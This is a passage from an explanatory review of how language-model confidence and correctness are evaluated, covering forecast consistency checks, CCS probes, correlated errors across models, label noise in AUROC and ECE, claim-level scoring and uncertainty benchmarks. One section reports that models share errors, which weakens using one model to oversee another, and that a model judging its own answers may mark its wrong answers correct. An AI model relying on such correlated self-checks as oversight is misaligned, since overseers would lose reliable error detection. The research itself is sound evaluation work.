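Forecasts allow more demanding checks, because the probabilities of related events have to obey rules. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues describe a model that gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. If the model traded at those prices, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use this guaranteed profit to measure how badly forecasts conflict, which lets them compare violations of different rules on one scale.

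Some of the rules link several questions. For any events A and B,

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

Suppose a model puts the chance of an interest rate rise at 50%, and the chance of a recession at 50% if rates rise and 30% if they don't. Its overall chance of a recession should then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 40%. If it gives 30% instead, at least one of the four numbers has to change, but the equation doesn't show which.

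These checks are attractive because researchers can run them without waiting for the outcomes, which may take years. Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

Part of this connection is mathematical. Let p be the model's forecast that one party wins, and let r be the forecast implied by its answer about the other party, assuming that one of the two must win. If y is 1 when the first party wins and 0 when it loses, the average Brier score of the two forecasts is

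$$\frac{(p-y)^2 + (r-y)^2}{2} = \left(\frac{p+r}{2} - y\right)^2 + \left(\frac{p-r}{2}\right)^2$$

The last term is a penalty for inconsistency, and it applies whoever wins. If the model gives each party a 60% chance, p is 0.6 and r is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.01. Replacing both with their average, 0.5, would reduce the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 in either case.

That is a small improvement. A model that gave the eventual loser 99% and the winner 1% would be perfectly consistent but have a Brier score of 0.98. So the penalty can't explain much of the difference between good and bad forecasters. A more likely explanation is that more capable models are better at both forecasting and giving consistent answers. If so, the checks could stop being a good guide to forecasting skill once developers trained models to pass them. A model that assigns 50% to everything passes the checks on negations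 and rewordings.

### Predictable changes of mind

Another check compares a model's forecasts before and after it reasons about a question. Suppose a model says 60% and is sure that more thought will bring it to 70%. Then it has no reason to say 60% now. The evidence it finds may raise or lower its estimate, but the expected change should be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{after}} \mid p_{\text{before}}\,] = p_{\text{before}}$$

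In *Martingale Score* (2025), Zhonghao He and colleagues turned this rule into a test that needs no answer key. They fitted a line that predicts the change in a model's estimate from its starting estimate. The slope should be zero. Suppose estimates that start at 70% rise to 78% on average, while those that start at 30% fall to 22%. The changes are +0.08 and −0.08, and the starting points are 0.40 apart, so the slope is 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. They found positive slopes in many models, on forecasting, questions about values and reviews of research papers, which means that the models' reasoning tended to push estimates further in the direction they already leaned. Where answers were available, larger positive slopes went with lower accuracy.

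However, a positive slope can also appear when reasoning improves the estimates. If statements that the model first rates 70% likely turn out true 78% of the time, the model was underconfident at first and reasoning corrected it. The slope proves that the two sets of estimates can't both be right, just as a contradiction does for plain answers, but finding out which set is wrong requires checking whether the statements were true. A slope of zero is weak evidence by itself, since a model that never changes its estimates also has a slope of zero.

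### Why coherence does not single out the truth

The hope behind all these checks is that enough of them would leave only the truth. One research program took this hope literally. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. For each statement and its negation, the probe reads the model's activations and outputs two numbers, p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes

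$$(1 - p_+ - p_-)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first part pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. The second part keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would also meet that condition.

| Output for the statement | Output for its negation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
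| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows contradict each other but get the same penalty, because the formula doesn't use the true answer. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the formula isn't a proper scoring rule. It rewards 0.99 over 0.60 no matter how confident the model actually is, so the outputs can't serve as probabilities.

Burns and colleagues nonetheless reported accuracies that were often above 80%. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements about science and companies. Their probes had very low penalties but were between 50% and 57% accurate, where 50% is the lowest possible score. One probe gave an average of 0.99 to statements without a "not" and 0.01 to statements with one. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both parts of the formula almost perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann had used the same step as Burns and colleagues to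 hide this cue, but it didn't work on these sentences.

Hiding the cue better might fix that. Adding further checks would also help, such as checking that two incompatible statements aren't both rated probable. The negation detector would fail this check because it would give 0.99 to both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that other properties obey the same rules as truth. Take the property of being true and commonly believed. For any statement x and any property F,

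$$P(x \text{ and } F) + P(\text{not } x \text{, or not } F) = 1$$

A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the negation test every time. Checking all the rules of probability would eliminate some probes that track something other than truth, but many would still pass. For example, a probe for Australia's capital might give Sydney 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1 because those are the shares of people who would name each city. Its numbers are never negative, add up to 1 and combine correctly, but it gives Sydney, a wrong answer, the highest probability.

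This is a strong argument against relying on coherence alone, but it leaves open how often coherent answers are true in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism. They searched for the set of labels that a model could most easily predict from one another, then trained the model on those labels. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to math problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. It did no better than chance at recovering an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method seems to find distinctions that are already prominent in a model. The distinction between true and false is often one of them, but nobody can assume so for a new subject where popular belief is false.

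Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it when producing text. Each condition is a matter of degree. Testing accuracy, unlike testing coherence, requires an answer key for at least some questions.

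### Asking other models

A different model might offer the independence that repeated samples lack, because companies train their models differently, which may lead to different mistakes. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B seldom shared Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

Broader comparisons are less encouraging because models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI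 Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

The two kinds of result are compatible. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, one of which may be especially tempting, whereas an open question has many. Tan and colleagues also counted only errors that both models made every time, which is stricter than counting a single match.

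Shared errors reduce what a second model adds. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right:

| | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong options | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Independent errors, 60% of shared ones match | 64% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, 60% of those match | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |

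If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4% of questions. In this example, tripling that share reduces the reliability of agreement more than making the wrong answers match does. Agreement is still useful, since it raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 91%, but about one in eleven agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in fifty for independent models.

Consulting more models doesn't make up for this. If the correctness labels of every pair of models have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n models' labels varies as much as the average of

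$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the last row of the table, ρ is 0.5. Ten such models are worth 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent ones by this measure, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Disagreement between models is informative even when their errors are correlated. If one answers Canberra and the other Sydney, at least one is wrong, and a person can look up the answer. In the last row, the models disagree on about 21% of questions. Checking those would catch most of their individual mistakes, but it would miss the 7.2% of questions on which they agree and are wrong.

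Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 30 of a key's 1,000 answers are wrong, and two good models give the true answer to all 30 of those questions. Both models are marked wrong on all 30. If each also makes 50 real mistakes, independently of the other, they will both be wrong on only two or three of the other 970 questions. The models would then appear to give the same wrong answer on more than 90% of the questions where both were marked wrong, even though nearly all of those answers were correct.

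## How correctness labels and test sets change the results

Mistakes in an answer key distort comparisons between models. They also distort ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and risk, because all four compare confidence with correctness labels. The amount of distortion depends on whether the mistakes are random.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and states 100% confidence after every right answer and 0% after every wrong one. Its ECE and Brier score are 0, and its AUROC is 1. If the judge then gives the wrong label to a random 10% of the answers, it rejects 80 right answers and accepts 20 wrong ones. Now 90% of the answers with 100% confidence count as right, as do 10% of the answers with 0% confidence. ECE and the Brier score both rise to 0.10, and the logarithmic score becomes infinite.

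The AUROC falls to 0.83. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a + b - 1)$$

Here A is the true AUROC, a is the share of accepted answers that really are right, and b is the share of rejected answers that really are wrong. In the example, a is 720/740 = 0.97 and b is 180/260 = 0.69.

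The same error rate lowers the measured AUROC more when the model is more accurate. If the model gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right, perfect confidence has a measured AUROC of 0.90. If it gets 950 right, the measured AUROC falls to 0.66, because 95 of the 140 answers the judge rejects are right. An answer key that was accurate enough for models from a few years ago can therefore be too noisy for today's more accurate models.

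Random labeling mistakes don't change the order of the methods, because they pull every AUROC toward 0.5 by the same factor. With 800 right answers, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.70, and perfect confidence would score 0.83. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13, so a researcher needs more questions to detect it.

### Mistakes that favor one method

Labels do more harm when their errors are correlated with a confidence score. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each are long. A worthless score gives high confidence to every short answer and low confidence to every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects 20 of the 30 long right answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.71, because long answers make up 40 of the 60 rejected answers and only 10 of the 40 accepted ones. With the same labels, a useful score with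 a true AUROC of 0.70 and no connection to length would fall to 0.63, and so rank below the worthless one.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real evaluations. They tested eight uncertainty methods with four models of about 7 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. They changed only how the answers were marked, comparing seven methods, some with several cutoffs. The models had to reply in a brief but complete sentence, and this requirement affected the results.

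ROUGE-L, a common way of marking, scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference in the same order. The usual version also penalizes extra words. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). When the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29. With a cutoff of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, the full sentence counts as wrong.

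To see which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from one of the models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between people and 0.80 to 0.85 between people and a judge based on Qwen2.5-72B, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa between people and ROUGE-L was 0 at a cutoff of 0.5 and about 0.46 at a cutoff of 0.1.

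The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with how answers were marked, and length explains much of the change. The probability of a whole answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, and here it had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length. Its correlation with correctness was 0.7 under ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1, but only 0.1 under the model judge. The researchers also tested the number of tokens as a measure of uncertainty. It was competitive with the real methods under markers based on shared words or similar meaning, but came last under the model judges.

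These results are a good reason to distrust older rankings based on word overlap. It is less clear how far to trust model judges, because the experiment used short factual answers and small models. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model to judge answers and to provide the confidence in them. A model that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia might state high confidence in that answer and then mark it correct. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this risk, because it then only has to compare two answers.

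Other traits of an answer could bias the results as length does. An unusual word might lower an answer's probability and also reduce its overlap with the reference answer. A judge might prefer a confident style, which would make stated confidence look more accurate than it is. Such effects are harder to find than a length bias, which can be checked by counting words.

### Dividing a long answer into claims

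Long answers need one label for each claim, and the result depends on how the evaluator divides the text into claims. For example, the sentence "Billy Snedden, an Australian politician, was born in Sydney in 1926" is false if it is labeled as a single claim, but if it is divided into smaller claims, only the birthplace is false, because he was born in Perth.

| Claims | Share right |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0/1 = 0% |
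| He was an Australian politician; he was born in Sydney in 1926 | 1/2 = 50% |
| He was Australian; he was a politician; he was born in Sydney; he was born in 1926 | 3/4 = 75% |

Dividing text into smaller claims helps locate errors, but it also adds claims that are almost impossible to get wrong, which can inflate a confidence score's AUROC. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.60 on 100 specific claims, half of them true. If the evaluator adds 100 obvious claims, all true and all with higher confidence than the specific ones, the AUROC rises to 0.87, even though the score is no better at finding the errors a reader would miss.

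The evaluator must also decide how to score claims that nobody can check. Suppose a reply contains six true claims, two false ones and two about a private conversation that left no record. Its accuracy is 75% if the evaluator drops the last two, 60% if they count as wrong and 80% if they count as right. Dropping them, as HalluHard does, is reasonable when the answer key is incomplete, but it also means a model isn't penalized for inventing details that nobody can check. A report can show how much this matters by giving the number of unchecked claims.

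Accuracy doesn't measure omissions. Suppose a good answer would include 12 facts. One model gives six of them and nothing false, while another gives all 12 and two false claims. The first answer is 100% accurate and the second 86%, but the first leaves out half of what the reader needed. If one of the missing facts is that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, the first answer could do more harm than the second. Measuring omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain, and people may disagree about that list.

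Claims from the same text are also less informative than the same number of separate answers, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. A biography with 30 claims whose labels have a correlation of 0.1 gives about as much information about average accuracy as 8 independent claims (30/(1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 7.7). A test with hundreds of claims from a few biographies therefore estimates average accuracy less precisely than a test with as many independent claims.

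### Confidence in single claims

Many uncertainty methods give one score to a whole reply and must be changed before they can score a single claim. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues cover 11 tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, including claim-level fact-checking in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They note that some methods are easy to adapt. For example, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of only the tokens in a claim, or ask the model whether each claim is true. Another method, claim-conditioned probability, swaps individual tokens for the model's own alternatives and checks whether the claim's meaning changes. If the claim is that someone was born in Perth, a likely alternative such as "Sydney" suggests uncertainty about the birthplace, but a synonym for "born" does not.

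Sampling is harder to adapt because another reply to the same question may never mention the claim. Vashurin and colleagues say that sampling methods can't work on claims for this reason. However, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues build on a method that uses sampling in their 2024 paper, *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They draw several replies, split some of them into claims, merge the duplicates and ask a model which replies support which claims. The simplest confidence score is the share of replies that support a claim. SelfCheckGPT scores sentences in the opposite direction, so a higher score means less support.

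If a claim's confidence is the share of replies that mention it, a reply that omits the claim counts the same as one that contradicts it. If two replies out of ten mention a politician's true middle name and the others leave it out, the name gets a confidence of 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their biography test by asking a question about each claim, though that required many more answers.

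Jiang and colleagues try to improve on the simple share of replies that support a claim by also considering which replies support it. They draw a network linking each claim to every reply that supports it, and score a claim by its closeness, which is higher when the claim is fewer steps, on average, from everything else in the network. Suppose two replies each make claims A, C, D and E, a third makes B and C, and a fourth makes only B. A and B each have the support of two of the four replies. But A is on average 20/8 = 2.5 steps from the replies and other claims, and B is 22/8 = 2.75 steps away, so A gets more confidence.

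In tests on biographies and on questions about obscure subjects, closeness improved AUPRC by an average of 6.8% over the best existing methods. AUPRC is roughly the average share of accepted claims that are true as the cutoff falls. The gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.75. The researchers then wrote new replies using only claims whose confidence was above a cutoff. At a cutoff where 95% of the claims were true, these replies contained 70% more true claims than those from other methods. Counting true claims this way is useful because a system can't do well by leaving almost everything out.

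Like other methods based on agreement, closeness can still favor a popular myth that most replies repeat over an accurate but unusual detail.

### Hedged wording

People who use chatbots usually see phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" instead of a number. Wang and Zhang tested whether such phrases carry information about correctness. They converted each phrase to a number with a fixed table and compared the results with other kinds of confidence, using four models and three sets of open questions:

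| | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Stated number | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Numbers for several candidate answers | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Hedges were informative but a poor guide to the actual chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B got 26% right. Its hedges had an ECE of 0.64, so if they were overconfident throughout, they conveyed an average confidence of about 90%. Its numerical confidence was just as poorly calibrated. The lowest AUROC for hedges was 0.58, for GPT-5-mini on questions about a passage.

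Some of the calibration error could come from the table used to convert the phrases into probabilities. Readers differ over what "probably" means, so no table is correct for everyone. AUROC depends only on the order of the phrases, and on that measure words were nearly as good as a single stated number. When Wang and Zhang combined hedges from five samples, AUROC rose to 0.79 and ECE fell to 0.15.

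This experiment compares wording with correctness labels, so it doesn't show whether the words match any internal uncertainty the model may have. A model that wrongly answers Sydney every time and adds "certainly" is using a word that fits its consistency. Another model might add "I could be mistaken" to every answer because people preferred polite answers during its training. Wang and Zhang similarly point out that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication.

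Hedging also complicates the labels. Under SimpleQA's rules, the doubt a model expresses doesn't affect its grade, which is reasonable for a test of factual knowledge but not for a test of how well a model informs its users.

### Two large comparisons

In June 2026, two groups published broad comparisons of uncertainty methods. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models and four question sets. Ou, Liang and colleagues, in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods with five models on trivia (TriviaQA), grade-school math (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). Neither group found a method that was best in every case.

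These are some of the results of Ou and colleagues for Qwen3-4B when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| | Trivia, AUROC | Trivia, ECE | Math, AUROC | Programming, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
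| Eccentricity | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On trivia, P(True) had the best AUROC of the 16 methods in this test but ranked 14th on ECE. Eccentricity, which measures how far sampled answers lie from their center, had the worst AUROC and the third-best ECE. Semantic entropy was useful on trivia but no better than chance on math and programming. The math result is less surprising given that a small model that can't write out its working gets very few of these problems right, which leaves few right answers to detect.

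Wang and Zhang found similar reversals. Of 11 sampling methods, one that rewords the question had the lowest average AUROC, 0.756, but the best average ECE, 0.12. Another method, which checks whether different chains of reasoning share steps, had an average AUROC of 0.70 on open questions and 0.50 on multiple-choice ones.

Small differences in these tables aren't a good reason to choose one method over another. The average AUROCs of the 11 sampling methods ranged from 0.756 to 0.783. Each test had 500 questions, and if a model gets 450 of them right, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparisons between methods are somewhat less uncertain than this suggests, because the methods rated the same answers.

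ECE also depends on how researchers turn a score with no natural scale into a number from 0 to 1. Wang and Zhang therefore rely mainly on AUROC to compare sampling methods. An ECE of 0.51 for semantic entropy may reflect the conversion more than the method.

Differences between studies can be larger than differences between methods. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also tested semantic entropy with a version of Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. The three results are so far apart that one would hardly guess they describe the same method:

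| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Srey and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Wang and Zhang | 0.81 | 0.21 |

The researchers used different prompts and versions of the model, which may explain part of the gap. Wang and Zhang report an AUROC of 0.81 for eccentricity with Qwen3-4B on trivia, compared with 0.34 in the other study. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score is informative but its direction is reversed. Correcting the direction would raise the 0.34 to 0.66, so one implementation may have mistakenly treated high uncertainty as high confidence.

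An overall ranking also depends on how much weight each measure gets. Ou and colleagues averaged each method's results over seven measures, and two methods based on the similarity of sampled answers did best. Two of the seven measures, the area under the risk-coverage curve and the area under its mirror image, add up to almost exactly 100% in the reported results, so the average counts the same information twice. The conclusion still has some independent support, because one of the winning methods was also among the best sampling methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison.

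### Are these scores only proxies?

Srey and colleagues argue that such instability is to be expected, because most uncertainty scores are proxies for correctness and don't measure it directly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most scores describe a model's behavior, such as the spread of its token probabilities or the agreement among its answers.
2. A model can behave the same way when it is right and when it is wrong.
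3. In that case, the score carries little information about correctness.
4. A score with little information about correctness can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

They prove the last step. If I is the mutual information between the score and the correctness label, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and p is the share of right answers, then

$$\left|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

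If half the answers are right and I is 0.01 nats, the right-hand side is 0.14, so the AUROC can't be above 0.64, however the score is designed.

The argument depends on its second step, which Srey and colleagues support by constructing a model that chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The two answers differ at one key point and are otherwise routine text. The model's token probabilities are equally spread out for both, so their entropy is almost no help in telling which answer is right. This proves that entropy can fail in this way, but not that it often does. In their tests on TriviaQA, the same kind of entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 for three models, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

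Their remedy, Truth Anchoring, is to learn the connection between the score and correctness from marked answers. A small neural network takes the score as its only input and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Training combines the logarithmic score with a penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. Here are four of the results:

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
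|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trivia, token entropy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, trivia, energy (from logits) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, obscure subjects, stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B, obscure subjects, score from activations | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The method usually repaired calibration, though it made the third score worse. Like Model A's confidence, the repaired score in the second row has a low ECE (0.04) but is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

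Reversing the original score would also have raised its AUROC from 0.18 to 0.82, which accounts for the apparently large gain in discrimination in the last row. The network can also learn subtler patterns. For example, if middling scores go with right answers and both extremes go with wrong ones, the AUROC can be 0.5 even though the score is informative. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't add information that the score lacks.

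Truth Anchoring also depends on the labels, which are only a proxy for the truth. If 10% of them are wrong at random, a perfectly trained network will never output more than 0.90 or less than 0.10. Someone who knows the error rate can correct for this by subtracting 0.10 from each output and dividing the result by 0.80. If long answers are wrongly labeled incorrect, the network may learn to score long answers too low, and a test with the same labels would count those low scores as correct.

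The researchers report that even a few marked examples, or labels from an imperfect checker, can improve a score. The remedy is therefore practical for a company that can mark some of its own questions.

### When neither 1 nor 0 fits

Better judges can't solve every labeling problem, because some statements are only partly true, or true on only one reading. "Snedden led the Liberal Party from 1972 to 1977" gives the right party and starting year but the wrong end year, since he left the post in 1975. Splitting the sentence into separate claims helps in this case. It helps less with "Smoking causes lung cancer in people who smoke heavily", which is true as a general statement about risk but false if it means that every heavy smoker gets the disease.

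An evaluator could give partly true answers a label of 0.5, but this changes what confidence means. A model that states 50% after such an answer gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If it states 50% about facts that turn out to be fully true half the time, its score is 0.25. A user who sees "50%" can't tell whether it means that the answer is half right or that it has an even chance of being fully right. Separate figures for the probability that an answer is right and how much of it is right would avoid this, but they would be harder to explain.

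Other labels were right when written but became wrong later. Suppose the correct answers to 50 of 1,000 questions have changed since the answer key was written. An older model gets 760 of the other 950 right and gives the outdated answer to 40 of the 50 changed questions. A newer model gets 779 of the 950 right and gives the current answer to 41 of the 50.

| | Accuracy according to the key | Actual accuracy |
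|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 76% |
| Newer model | 78% | 82% |

The answer key puts the older model ahead when it is actually six points behind. Adding a date to each question fixes the labels, but the test then measures whether a model knows what was true on that date, which may not be what users want to know.

Contested statements are harder because there may be no agreed answer to put in the key. Some disputes are about facts nobody has established yet, such as whether a new drug will prove safe over 20 years. These have a right answer, so evaluators can treat them like forecasts and wait for it. Other disputes depend on a definition. Whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer depends partly on where one decides each river begins and ends. The best reply may explain the disagreement, but if the key contains only "the Nile", a judge would probably mark that reply as an abstention or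 an error.

One response is to record several experts' judgments instead of forcing a single label. If three out of four accept an answer, its label is 0.75. This preserves the disagreement, but a model that matches the label is tracking expert opinion, and the fourth expert may be right. Another response is to attribute the claim to a source, for example by asking which river is longer according to a particular encyclopedia. That question has a definite answer, but a model can get it right even if the encyclopedia is wrong.
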